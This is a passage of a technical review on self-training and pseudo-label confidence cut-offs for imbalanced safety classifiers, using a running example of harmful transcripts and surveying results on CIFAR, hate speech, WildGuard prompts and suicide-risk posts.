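The rule accepts more labels for a class with a low count, on the assumption that the network has learned that class poorly. Zhang and colleagues note that the count is a good measure of learning when the classes are about equally common in the unlabelled data. In the running example, the cut-off for "harmful" would be 0.95 × 300 / 90,000, or about 0.003. Every transcript labelled "harmful" already scores above 0.5, so FlexMatch would keep all 1,230 of these labels, including the 495 wrong ones. About 1.3% of transcripts would be labelled "harmful", which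 is close to the true base rate and could hide that 40% of the "harmful" labels are wrong.

FlexMatch had a lower error rate than FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels (39.94% versus 46.42%), but a higher one on photographs of house numbers with 40 labels (8.19% versus 3.81%). The higher error rate may be partly because some digits are much more common than others in these photographs.

FreeMatch sets its cut-offs from averages instead of counts. Its overall cut-off is the network's average confidence on unlabelled data, and it lowers this cut-off for classes with a low average probability. For a calibrated classifier at a 1% base rate, the cut-offs would be about 0.01 for "harmful" and 0.99 for "safe". Like FlexMatch, FreeMatch doesn't distinguish a rare class from a poorly learned one. It would keep every "harmful" label in the example, but its stricter cut-off for "safe" would remove some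 doubtful "safe" labels.

In *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that these rules base cut-offs on recall when they should use precision. Accepting more labels for a low-recall class makes sense if its precision is high, but a class can be low in both. Their method, SEVAL, uses held-out human labels to choose cut-offs that give every class the same target precision. If a class already exceeds the target, SEVAL keeps all its labels. The paper shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, equal precision across classes maximizes the number of correct labels among a fixed number kept.

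SEVAL's behavior in the running example would depend on the assumed base rate. The standard version weights the held-out examples to count all classes equally, because the researchers assume an evenly balanced test set. With a target precision of 95%, the two possible weightings give opposite results.

| Assumed share of harmful cases | Precision of "harmful" labels | Precision of "safe" labels | Result |
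|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.7% | Keeps every "safe" label and restricts "harmful" ones |
| 50% | 99.3% | 79% | Keeps every "harmful" label and restricts "safe" ones |

SEVAL would keep all 45 severe cases that the classifier labelled "safe" if it used the true base rate, and all 495 false alarms if it used equal weights. Equal weights in effect treat a missed harmful transcript as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so a developer could choose the weights according to how bad each error is.

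On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, Li and colleagues reported accuracies of 67.8% for FixMatch, 74.0% for FlexMatch and 77.0% for SEVAL's cut-offs. They also tested a case closer to safety work, with ten human labels per class but an imbalance ratio of 10 in the unlabelled pool. In that test, FreeMatch was less accurate than FixMatch (58.4% against 65.3%). SEVAL reached 68.3% when it also corrected the predictions before choosing labels.

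Newer methods use other signals. *SST* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets each class's cut-off by averaging the scores above a floor such as 0.5 and multiplying the average by a constant. A class's rarity doesn't lower its cut-off directly, because the method averages scores instead of counting them. *SST* updates the cut-offs only after each full round of training, since a half-trained network gives less reliable scores. If the classifier in the example were calibrated, the averages would be about 0.60 for "harmful" and 0.997 for "safe". With a constant of 1, these averages would be the cut-offs, so the method would still keep many doubtful "harmful" labels.

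*When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026), which classifies every pixel of an image, adjusts the confidence cut-off in two ways. It lowers the cut-off for classes the network has learned poorly, and raises it for classes the network predicts more often than their share of the labelled data would suggest. Recall on the rare classes was 77.11% with the first adjustment alone, 76.29% with the second alone and 86.40% with both. However, if half of a safety classifier's labelled data were "harmful", the second adjustment would treat a 1% rate of "harmful" predictions as far too low, even if that rate were correct.

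*ThreshGuide* (2026), which identifies organs in three-dimensional scans, uses labelled scans to set its cut-offs and makes them stricter for classes whose pseudo-labels are often wrong. This approach would suit the "harmful" class in the example better than a rule that lowers the cut-off just because the class is rare.

### Different kinds of harm

Making the "harmful" and "safe" classes equal in size still leaves the different kinds of harm out of proportion. If the developer repeats each of the 300 kept "harmful" labels 300 times, the classes are balanced, but for every severe case there are still 285 overt and 14 disguised ones, instead of the true 14 overt and 5 disguised. The classifier would also train on the same severe transcript 300 times, and might learn its wording instead of what makes it dangerous.

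Lowering the cut-off for "harmful" would recover at most four more of the 50 severe cases, because the classifier labelled only five of them "harmful". The other 45 have the pseudo-label "safe". The developer would need a stricter cut-off for "safe" to keep those 45 out of training, but they may score much like ordinary safe transcripts.

Another option is to treat each kind of harm as its own category. *Learning Semantic-Aware Threshold for Multi-Label Image Recognition with Partial Labels* (2025) works with images that can belong to several categories at once and uses the scores of labelled examples to set positive and negative cut-offs for each category. A safety classifier that scores each kind of harm separately could do the same, leaving transcripts that score between the two cut-offs unlabelled instead of calling them safe.

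This needs labelled examples of every hazard, and a random seed set may contain only one severe case. When a class is missing from a batch of labelled data, *ThreshGuide* keeps the previous cut-off, so the cut-off for severe harm would depend on a single transcript. SEVAL can pool classes of similar size when each has fewer than ten held-out examples, but different hazards may need different cut-offs.

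## When surrounding examples correct a wrong label

Self-training sometimes corrects a wrong label, whereas a confidence cut-off can only discard it. The correction happens because training on one transcript changes the scores of similar ones. If a harmful transcript has the pseudo-label "safe" but most transcripts like it have the label "harmful", the student may label it "harmful" too. FixMatch's training on altered copies makes this correction more likely.

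Whether surrounding examples correct a wrong label depends on how the examples are grouped. Amini and colleagues describe the field's basic assumption as smoothness, meaning that two examples in the same dense region should have the same class and the boundary between classes should run through sparse regions. Unlabelled data help only if the groups they form are related to the labels.

### The expansion assumption

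In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) worked out how many correctly labelled neighbours a mislabelled example needs for its label to be corrected. They call two examples neighbours if small alterations that should leave the class unchanged could turn both into the same example. For text, two requests would be neighbours if light rewording could turn both into the same sentence.

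A class *i* has the expansion property if every sufficiently small set *V* of examples satisfies

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min(c × Pᵢ(V), 1)  whenever  Pᵢ(V) ≤ a

- Pᵢ(V) is the share of class *i* that lies in *V*.
- N(V) is *V* together with all its neighbours.
- *c* is the expansion factor, and *a* is the size up to which sets have to expand.

With c = 4, for example, any set containing 5% of the harmful transcripts must grow to at least 20% of them when its neighbours are added. The pseudo-label theorem has three conditions.

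1. The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class. Its highest error rate on any class is ā.
2. Every set up to size ā expands by a factor c̄ greater than 3.
3. At most a small share μ of examples have an altered version that truly belongs to another class.

The *c* in the theorem is the smaller of c̄ and 1/ā, since a set of mistakes can't expand beyond the whole class. The student is the classifier that minimizes

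(c + 1)/(c − 1) × D + 2c/(c − 1) × R − teacher's error

Here *D* is the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the pseudo-label, and *R* is the share on which some allowed alteration changes the student's answer. The teacher's error is a constant and doesn't affect the choice. The theorem then guarantees that

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If μ is 0 and c is 6, the student makes at most 40% as many errors as the teacher. At c = 3 that limit would be 100%, which wouldn't guarantee any improvement, so the theorem requires c to be greater than 3.

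The proof first shows that the student's error is never larger than the quantity it minimizes. Suppose a student copies a large set of the teacher's mistakes. By expansion, the correctly labelled neighbours of those mistakes outnumber them. A student that labels neighbours consistently has to mislabel these too, so it contradicts more pseudo-labels than it would by correcting the mistakes. The proof then bounds the minimized quantity. A classifier that gave every example its true label would have *D* equal to the teacher's error and *R* at most μ, so its value of the quantity would be no larger than the right-hand side of the guarantee. The best student's value is at least as low, so its error also satisfies the guarantee.

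*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) explains how a stronger student can correct a weaker teacher's errors. The explanation uses a related condition, expansion between the wrongly and correctly labelled parts of a class.

### An example with ten transcripts

In this example, ten harmful transcripts are dots in a circle, each linked to its neighbours, the three nearest dots on either side. Counting the dots themselves, one dot has a neighbourhood of seven and any two have a neighbourhood of at least eight, so sets of up to two dots expand by a factor of at least 4. If the teacher labels two adjacent dots "safe", then ā = 0.2 and c = 4. The student's penalty is 5/3 for each disagreement with a pseudo-label and 8/3 for each inconsistent transcript. When two linked dots get different labels, at least one of them is inconsistent, because the altered version they share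 can match only one of the labels.

The table compares three things the student could do, keeping the same costs throughout.

| Teacher's labels | Call all ten "harmful" | Call all ten "safe" | Copy the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent dots wrong | **3.3** | 13.3 | 5.3 |
| Six adjacent dots wrong | 10.0 | **6.7** | 10.7 |
| Two dots wrong, linked only to each other | 3.3 | 13.3 | **0** |

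In the first row, the eight correct labels outvote the two wrong ones. With six wrong labels, the majority is wrong, and the student also mislabels the four transcripts that the teacher got right. In the last row, the two mislabelled transcripts have no links to the eight correctly labelled ones, so the student incurs no penalty for copying their wrong labels.

### Tests on images

Expansion is a property of all the examples that could occur, and Wei and colleagues don't expect it to hold within a training set, where examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours. They therefore tested it with an image generator, whose output they could search exhaustively. They trained a classifier on generated pictures of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, trucks and fruit, and it misclassified about 6.3% of them. For each of 200 new images of each kind, they then searched for the nearest image that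 the classifier got wrong. For 20% of the new images, they found one that looked almost identical. The neighbourhood of the mistakes was therefore about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes.

They then used this classifier as the teacher and trained a student to answer consistently. Accuracy rose from 93.74% to 95.69%, and the student correctly classified about 67% of the misclassified neighbours that the search had found. It corrected mistakes more often when they were closer to the starting image. These results support the mechanism but don't show how widely it applies. The measured expansion of 3.2 is for all the mistakes taken together, while the theorem requires every smaller set of them to expand too. The search also looked near ordinary images, so it would rarely have found an isolated group of mistakes.

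In another experiment, Wei and colleagues separated the effect of pseudo-labels from that of consistency. They trained a network on plain handwritten digits, then self-trained it on two harder sets of unlabelled digits.

| Training | Digits on coloured backgrounds | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled plain digits only | 57.3% | 35.8% |
| Pseudo-labels | 60.7% | 38.3% |
| Pseudo-labels and consistency | 79.8% | 41.7% |
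| Full method | 93.8% | 46.8% |

The full method also makes the network's inner layers more stable and lets the student ignore some of the pseudo-labels that fit worst. Both teachers were wrong more than a third of the time, so the theorem covers neither case. The good result on coloured backgrounds shows that the theorem's conditions aren't necessary for success. On house numbers, where nearly two-thirds of the initial labels were wrong, even the full method left most digits misclassified.

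### What the theorem allows in the running example

The classifier in the running example mislabels 265 of the 1,000 harmful transcripts and 495 of the 99,000 safe ones. Its error rate is higher on the harmful class, at 26.5%, which is just under the limit of a third and caps *c* at 1/0.265, or about 3.8. Even if no harmful transcript had a safe neighbour, the theorem would guarantee only that the student makes at most 72% of the teacher's 760 errors, which is 548. The student could therefore still miss all 265 harmful transcripts that the teacher missed.

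The developer could train with both classes weighted equally. The theorem would then give a useful limit for the harmful class, since the student would miss at most about 195 of the 1,000 harmful transcripts. But the missed transcripts could include all 50 severe cases, even if the student had 95% recall on harmful transcripts.

A confidence cut-off can make the theorem inapplicable. In the earlier example, the cut-off kept 470 of the harmful transcripts, 300 labelled "harmful" and 170 labelled "safe". The error rate on the harmful class was therefore 36%, above the theorem's limit.

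Disguised harm causes a different problem because it resembles ordinary conversation. In this example, the μ term multiplies the share of transcripts that have a close variant in the opposite class by about 2.7. If more than about 78 of the 100,000 transcripts had such a variant, the guarantee would be no better than the teacher's error rate. The example contains 250 disguised cases, and changing a single word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

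### Scattered and isolated severe cases

Suppose first that the severe cases are scattered among harms the classifier already recognizes. For example, a request for help with a mass poisoning might use much the same wording as common requests for help with violence. If a severe case labelled "safe" has ten overt cases as neighbours, the classifier will have labelled about nine of them "harmful", because it catches 90% of overt harm. A student that gives all eleven transcripts the same label contradicts two pseudo-labels if it chooses "harmful" and nine if it chooses "safe", so it will probably choose "harmful" and correct the mistake.

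Now suppose that the 50 severe cases resemble only each other, perhaps because they use technical language found nowhere else in the data. Of their pseudo-labels, 45 are "safe" and 5 are "harmful". Labeling all 50 cases "safe" contradicts only 5 pseudo-labels, while labeling them all "harmful" contradicts 45. A consistent student therefore learns to label them all "safe", and recall on severe harm falls from 10% to zero. The same training that corrects the scattered cases removes the few correct labels in this isolated group.

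Strictly, the theorem wouldn't apply to the isolated group. The 50 cases make up 5% of the harmful class, so they would have to expand, and they don't. But Wei and colleagues also prove a relaxed version that exempts any set of mistakes smaller than a chosen share *q* of all the data and adds 2*q* to the limit on the student's error. The severe cases are 0.05% of all transcripts, so exempting them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the limit. A developer could therefore have a guarantee that looks almost as good but doesn't cover severe harm.

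### Which groups benefit

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how unevenly different groups benefit from training on pseudo-labels. They trained one classifier on the human labels alone, one on human labels and pseudo-labels, and one on true labels for all the data. For each group of examples, they calculated

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all true labels − accuracy before)

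A ratio of 1 means that the pseudo-labels were as useful as true labels, and a negative ratio means that the group lost accuracy. Their theory, which considers a single round of pseudo-labelling, approximates the ratio as

benefit ratio ≈ 1 − e/Δ

where *e* is the error rate of the group's labels once the pseudo-labels are included, and Δ is how much a standard limit on the error falls when the group has more training examples. A group loses when the harm from wrong labels exceeds the gain from extra data. In the running example, the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of overt, 60% of disguised and 90% of severe cases. If Δ were 0.5 for all three, the ratios would be about 0.8, −0.2 and −0.8. A group with few human labels has a larger Δ, which offsets some of this. The formula compares two upper limits on error, so it is better at ranking groups than at predicting the size of a gain or loss.

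The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. With 150 human labels on CIFAR-10, two of the ten classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four did under UDA, which trains a model to give consistent answers on altered copies of the same example. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to sort CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, then checked accuracy on the 100 narrower categories inside them. Categories with higher initial accuracy tended to benefit more, and some of the others lost accuracy. Severe harm is likewise a small category inside the broad class "harmful". The exceptions to the theory included weak classes that gained accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that methods which update their labels throughout training can repair some early mistakes.

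Their test on toxic comments is closest to safety work. They group comments by the race mentioned and by whether the comment is truly toxic. The table gives benefit ratios with 400 human labels from the original, uneven data. It also gives them with 400 and 800 human labels after both the labelled and unlabelled comments were reweighted to balance the groups.

| Group | Original, 400 labels | Balanced, 400 labels | Balanced, 800 labels |
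|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Asian | 24.7% | 28.6% | 13.0% |
| Toxic, Black | 21.8% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Toxic, Latin | 28.2% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| Toxic, white | −9.6% | 40.6% | 24.0% |
| Non-toxic, Asian | 27.3% | 15.4% | 3.9% |
| Non-toxic, Black | −8.3% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Non-toxic, Latin | −13.8% | 6.9% | 16.7% |
| Non-toxic, white | 29.5% | −7.4% | 20.0% |

Three of the eight groups lost accuracy on the original data. The classifier missed more toxic comments that mention white people, even though these were the largest group, and it raised more false alarms on two non-toxic groups. The average benefit was also small, about 12% of what true labels would have brought.

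One group still had a loss after the researchers balanced the groups, but none did after they doubled the human labels. A developer can't fully copy the balancing step because it requires knowing which group each unlabelled comment belongs to. Some of the individual figures are also likely to be noisy. The researchers set aside a tenth of the comments for testing, and the original data contained only 282 toxic comments in the Latin group. If the split was even, the test set had about 28 of them, and each one would change the group's accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

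### Repeated self-training with unequal classes

Unequal class sizes can cause trouble even without isolated groups. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyses a case where each class is a single round cloud of points and the classifier is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, the bias. The classifier trains on true labels once, then in each later round it labels a fresh batch of data and trains only on those pseudo-labels. The analysis uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched simulations.

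When the classes were equally common, self-training for many rounds came close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on true labels for all the same data. When the classes were unequal, self-training still improved on the first classifier but fell short of that accuracy, even though Takahashi chose the training settings that gave the lowest true error, which a developer without true labels couldn't do.

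In this model, training on soft pseudo-labels alone would leave the classifier unchanged, as in the single training step described earlier. The improvement comes from the penalty on large weights, which shrinks weights that reflect noise faster than those that reflect the real difference between the classes. The latter affect the scores more, so matching the soft labels offsets more of their shrinkage. As a result, the classifier gradually separates the classes along the right direction.

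The penalty doesn't apply to the bias, which is where the problem arises. If the logits of harmful transcripts average *B* + *m*, those of safe transcripts average *B* − *m*, and both have a spread of *s*, then

error = ρ × H((m + B)/s) + (1 − ρ) × H((m − B)/s)

Here ρ is the base rate, *B* is the bias, and H(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term measures missed harm and the second measures false alarms. Shrinking the weights reduces *m* and *s* together but does not change *B*. For example, the starting values might be *m* = 2, *s* = 1 and *B* = −1.

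| Size of weights | *m* | *s* | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 84% | 0.13% |
| Half | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.003% |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2% | Almost zero |

The classifier separates the two classes equally well in all three rows. Its recall collapses only because the bias now outweighs everything else.

For a version with squared loss, Takahashi derives how fast both processes run. The time needed to find the right direction, divided by the time in which the useful weights shrink, is

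σ² / (8ρ(1 − ρ))

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 0.5625, a value used in the paper, the result is 0.28 for equally common classes and 7.1 at a base rate of 1%. By the time the direction has improved by a comparable amount, the useful weights have shrunk to about 75% of their original size in the balanced case and to less than 0.1% in the other. Weaker penalties slow down both processes equally, so they don't change this ratio.

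Takahashi proposes moving gradually from soft to hard labels, which counteracts the shrinking, and fixing the bias at its value from the first classifier. Together, these changes made self-training perform nearly as well as training on true labels even when the smaller class made up only 20% of the data, though that is still far from 1%. The tests also used labelled and unlabelled data with the same class proportions. If half of a safety classifier's seed labels were "harmful", fixing the bias would preserve a tendency to flag too much.

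### Checking the assumptions on safety data

Some of these conditions are easy to check. A developer can measure consistency without labels by rewording new transcripts and counting how often the classifier's output changes. People can check whether the classes are well separated by reading pairs of original and reworded transcripts and noting when the rewording makes a safe text harmful or a harmful text safe.

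The teacher's error rate on harmful transcripts takes more work to measure. At a base rate of 1%, people would have to label 10,000 random transcripts to find about 100 harmful ones. If the teacher missed 26.5% of those, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 35%, so the developer still couldn't be sure that the true rate was below a third. The same sample would contain about five severe cases, too few to estimate the error rate on severe cases separately.

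Expansion can't be confirmed directly because it concerns every possible subset of a class, but a developer can look for counterexamples by taking harmful transcripts that the classifier missed and searching for similar ones that it labelled correctly. If a cluster of misses has no such neighbours, self-training is unlikely to correct it, and people should label it. A different model should measure similarity, since a classifier that mistakes disguised threats for ordinary conversation may also represent the two as similar. The search covers only misses that people have already found, so it may miss an isolated group of severe cases.

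## Adding noise to the student

On handwritten digits, Wei and colleagues gained far more from training the student to answer consistently than from pseudo-labels alone. One way to encourage consistency is to add noise, or random changes, to the student's training examples while the teacher labels the originals. This works well with photographs, but a small change to a text can change whether it is harmful.

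### Noisy Student

The best-known version is Noisy Student, which Xie, Luong and colleagues developed at Google and described in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2020).

1. The developer trains a teacher on the labelled images, with noise.
2. The teacher labels the unlabelled images with the noise switched off, which makes the labels as accurate as possible.
3. The developer drops images with low confidence and evens out the class sizes.
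4. A student at least as large as the teacher trains on both sets of images, with noise.
5. The student becomes the next teacher, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The noise has three parts. Each image goes through two random alterations, such as a change in contrast. The student also trains with dropout and with stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. The teacher labels images with its full network, so a student with missing parts has to match a stronger model.

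Without noise, as in the single training step described earlier, a soft label of 0.30 has no effect on a student that also scores the transcript at 0.30. If noise lowers the student's score to 0.20, the gradient is −0.10, and training raises the score back towards 0.30. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's score despite the noise, whether or not that score is right.

Xie and colleagues took their unlabelled images from a Google collection of about 300 million. They kept images with a confidence above 0.3, far below FixMatch's 0.95, mainly to remove pictures that belonged to none of the classes. They then took the 130,000 images with the highest confidence in each class, repeating images in classes that had too few. This gave 130 million training images, 81 million of them distinct. Balancing the classes this way suited ImageNet because its classes are about equally common, unlike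 harmful and safe text.

The best model came from three rounds of training. In the first, a medium-sized teacher trained a much larger student. In the next two, the larger network retrained on its own labels. The final model set records at the time.

| Test | Best earlier model | Same network, no self-training | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 86.4% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| Unusually difficult photographs, accuracy | 61.0% | 49.6% | 83.7% |
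| Corrupted photographs, error score | 45.7 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| Slightly altered photographs, rate of changed answers | 27.8 | 23.7 | 12.2 |

The last two rows compare each model with an older network that scores 100, and lower scores are better. The improvement is much larger on difficult photographs than on ordinary ones. Some of the corruptions, such as changes in brightness, resemble the training noise, but the overlap is small. The gain on ImageNet was about 0.8 percentage points with only one round and a student the same size as its teacher.

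### Removing the noise

The preprint *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) also reports an experiment in which the researchers removed parts of the noise from a medium-sized network.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 84.0% |
| Self-training with all the noise | 85.1% |
| Without image alterations | 84.6% |
| Without any noise | 84.3% |
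| With noise in the teacher as well | 84.4% |

Self-training gained only 0.3 points without noise, compared with 1.1 points with all the noise. Even without altered images, dropout and stochastic depth raised the gain to 0.6 points. This result is encouraging for text because these techniques change the network, not the example, so they can't turn a harmful text into a harmless one.

Noise doesn't make up for a weak teacher, though. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) tested the Noisy Student design on smaller datasets. With soft labels, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7% to 81.2% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher was only 63.9% accurate, the student's accuracy fell to 62.2% with soft labels and 59.2% with hard ones. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting on the teacher's mistakes. Accuracy reached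 65.9% when each student started from the weights of an earlier model instead of from scratch.

They also left random crops and mirror images out of the training on house numbers. Mirroring a picture of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but cropping or mirroring a digit may.

### When noise changes what a text means

All of these methods assume that noise rarely changes the true label (the μ term in the theorem of Wei and colleagues accounts for the exceptions). *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey of ways to alter text for training, defines the "safety" of a method as the probability that it preserves the label, a sense unrelated to AI safety. The safest methods aren't always the most useful, because a very mild alteration may teach the classifier little. In work that the survey cites, randomly swapping or deleting words improved classifiers more than replacing words with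 synonyms, although synonyms preserve labels more reliably.

Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, had people read the first 500 altered sentences from each method and check whether the labels should have changed. One method replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary database, and another uses the language model BERT to fill in hidden words. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back. The researchers also asked GPT-3 to rewrite sentences so that they still fitted their labels. The table shows the share of sentences whose label should have changed, for messages from a question-and-answer site and for tweets.

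| Method | Hateful messages | Other messages | Hateful tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Words filled in by BERT | 5.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Back-translation | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 rewrites | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most methods changed hateful sentences more often than other sentences, probably because losing one word can remove the hate. In one message, back-translation dropped the word "gay", used as an insult, leaving a harmless question labelled as bullying. Jahan and colleagues removed most such cases by discarding altered sentences whose BERT representations differed too much from those of the originals.

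At a low base rate, however, changes to safe text matter more. Suppose the developer in the running example makes one copy of each transcript using synonyms, and labels change at the rates for messages. Of the 735 harmful transcripts with correct labels, about 37 would have a harmless copy labelled "harmful". Of the 98,505 safe ones, about 985 would have a harmful copy labelled "safe", nearly four times the 265 harmful transcripts that the teacher missed. Even if a check of 500 safe sentences found no changes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 590 copies. These figures are probably too high for most kinds of harm, because changing a single word can make a message abusive but will rarely turn a harmless question into a request for help with a serious crime.

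Reworded copies also repeat the teacher's mistakes. If the developer rewords the 45 severe cases that the teacher labelled "safe", the next classifier gets 45 more severe cases with the same wrong label. Rewording helps only if it makes a missed case resemble others that the teacher labelled correctly.

### Results on abusive text

*Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* (Leite, Scarton and Silva, 2023) tested whether adding noise to text improves self-training. The researchers used two human-labelled datasets: OLID, a set of tweets of which about a third are offensive, and ConvAbuse, a set of conversations in which some users abuse a chatbot. The unlabelled pool was 365,456 tweets they had found by searching for common words such as "in" and "not".

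The researchers trained five models from the BERT family, ranging from 66 million to 354 million parameters. The student was the same size as the teacher. In each round, the teacher labelled the tweets, and the researchers dropped labels below 80% confidence and kept equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets. For the noisy version, they added one altered copy of each remaining tweet and gave it the original's label. They altered the tweet by translating it into German and back, replacing 30% of the words with synonyms, or swapping 30% of the words with their neighbours.

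Plain self-training beat training on human labels alone in all ten combinations of model and dataset. It raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Adding text noise usually didn't improve the score further. Plain self-training had the best score, or tied for it, in seven of the ten combinations, and back-translation never came first.

Every noisy version still did better than training on human labels alone, and many of the differences between noisy and plain self-training were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so these results don't show that text noise is very harmful. The scores for synonyms and swapped words are also identical in nine of the ten combinations, which is odd for two different methods. All the models trained with dropout, so even the "plain" version had some noise. The experiment tested altered text, so it didn't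 test whether noise inside the network helps.

To find out why altered text didn't help, Leite and colleagues had the first teacher label both the original tweets and their altered copies. The two labels differed in 23.8% of cases with back-translation, 23.5% with synonyms and 23.3% with swapped words. With back-translation, slightly over half of the changes were from offensive to inoffensive.

Back-translation changed the classifier's label for a quarter of the tweets, but that doesn't mean it changed the meaning of a quarter of them. A label can change because the meaning changed or because the classifier made an error. In one example, back-translation turned "Bitches and sports" into "Females and Sport", which removed the insult, so the new label was reasonable. In another, swapping words turned "I HATE ALL OF YOU" into "ALL I HATE OF YOU", which is just as hostile, but the classifier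 no longer labeled it offensive. Noise is meant to correct this kind of error by teaching the student to give both versions the same label. The figure also leaves out tweets whose meaning changed but whose label stayed the same.

No one relabelled the altered tweets, so Leite and colleagues couldn't separate these cases. In the human checks by Jahan and colleagues, back-translation changed the correct label of only 1.0% to 1.5% of hateful sentences, which suggests that real changes are much rarer. The data and translation systems were different, but if the rates are at all similar, most of the 23.8% reflects an unstable classifier. Changed meanings are then less likely to explain the disappointing results. The pool may already have been varied enough that altered copies added little.

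### Results on prompts and responses

Dinută and colleagues tested self-training on the kind of text that safety classifiers check in AI systems. Their data came from WildGuard, a collection of prompts and model responses that emphasizes attempts to get around safeguards. They gave a 180-million-parameter model either 200 or 2,000 labelled examples, half of them "harmful", and treated the rest of the training set as unlabelled. They tried FixMatch and two later methods: MarginMatch, which also checks whether a pseudo-label has been stable over earlier training, and MultiMatch, which uses several classification heads.

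The researchers used two kinds of text noise. One was back-translation through Russian, German, French or Romanian, which they found often changed the text too little and sometimes changed it completely. For the other, they prompted two small language models without the usual safeguards to find potentially harmful words, replace them with alternatives that kept the malicious intent, and lightly reword the rest. This is a sensible way to preserve harmful labels, but they don't report having people check the results. The instruction could also make a safe prompt more harmful, for example if a model rewrote an innocent question about killing a computer process as one about violence.

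With 2,000 labels, MultiMatch using language-model rewrites raised F1 on WildGuard prompts from 0.828 to 0.856. Training on all 77,000 labels gave 0.870, so self-training closed about two-thirds of the gap. On responses, the best F1 was 0.709, compared with 0.689 for the 2,000 labels alone and 0.721 for all 34,000 labels.

The results were worse on a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected for content moderation. With 2,000 labelled examples, F1 was 0.659 without self-training and between 0.579 and 0.630 with it, across all six combinations of method and noise. The three combinations that used language-model rewrites scored lowest on this set, although they scored highest on WildGuard prompts. With 200 labelled examples, five of the six combinations beat the 0.531 from the labelled examples alone, so self-training helped on this set only when the first classifier was weak.

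The table compares some of these results with those of Leite and colleagues. F1 scores are out of 100. The first two rows give macro-F1, and the last two give F1 for the "harmful" class.

| Test | Labelled examples only | Self-training, original text | Self-training, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, BERT-base | 77.2 | 78.7 | 78.1–78.3 |
| ConvAbuse, RoBERTa-large | 86.0 | 86.2 | 86.6–86.9 |
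| WildGuard prompts, 2,000 labels | 82.8 | Not tested | 83.6–85.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation set, 2,000 labels | 65.9 | Not tested | 57.9–63.0 |

Dinută and colleagues suggest that their model was too small to generalize well and that the unlabelled data weren't varied enough, since they came from the same collection as the labelled data. If so, self-training may have fitted the classifier to patterns in WildGuard prompts, many of which GPT models wrote, and made it worse at detecting harm that looks different. The pseudo-labels and the altered text could each have contributed. Unlike Leite and colleagues, Dinută and colleagues didn't include a version with unaltered text, so their results can't separate the two effects.

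Neither study measured recall by the kind or severity of harm. In the running example, self-training could raise recall on overt harm from 90% to 95% and lower recall on severe harm from 10% to zero. The classifier would then catch 35 more overt cases and 5 fewer severe ones, and its F1 score would go up.

### Recall by severity

Some mental health studies do separate their results by severity, although they don't test text noise. Lovitt, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning*, sorted posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels. They had 500 labelled posts and 1,500 unlabelled ones. Only 41 of the labelled posts were in the rarest level, "attempt", which meant that the poster described a past suicide attempt.

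The researchers first tried a confidence cut-off. Almost all the pseudo-labels it kept belonged to the most common level, and the imbalance grew with each round. They then switched to keeping the most confident quarter of the predictions for each level. They repeated the procedure five times and took a majority vote on each post. In a further version, two people checked the 444 posts on which the five runs disagreed and found that 35% of the majority labels were wrong.

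| Level | Recall, human labels only | With pseudo-labels | After partial checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit mention of suicide | 66.4% | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 66.6% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| A plan or self-harm | 64.6% | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| Past attempt | 46.7% | 58.1% | 68.3% |

So self-training can improve recall on a rare and serious category, at least when the developer reserves a share of the pseudo-labels for it. Precision on past attempts also rose, from 46.7% to 69.0%, before anyone checked the labels. But the evidence is thin, because each test set contained only about eight posts in this category and one post could change recall by about 12 points. Recall also varied widely between test sets until people corrected some of the labels. The test posts had helped train four of the five models that voted on the pseudo-labels, which may have inflated the scores. A separate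 test on 100 hidden posts gave a similar overall result but no breakdown by level.

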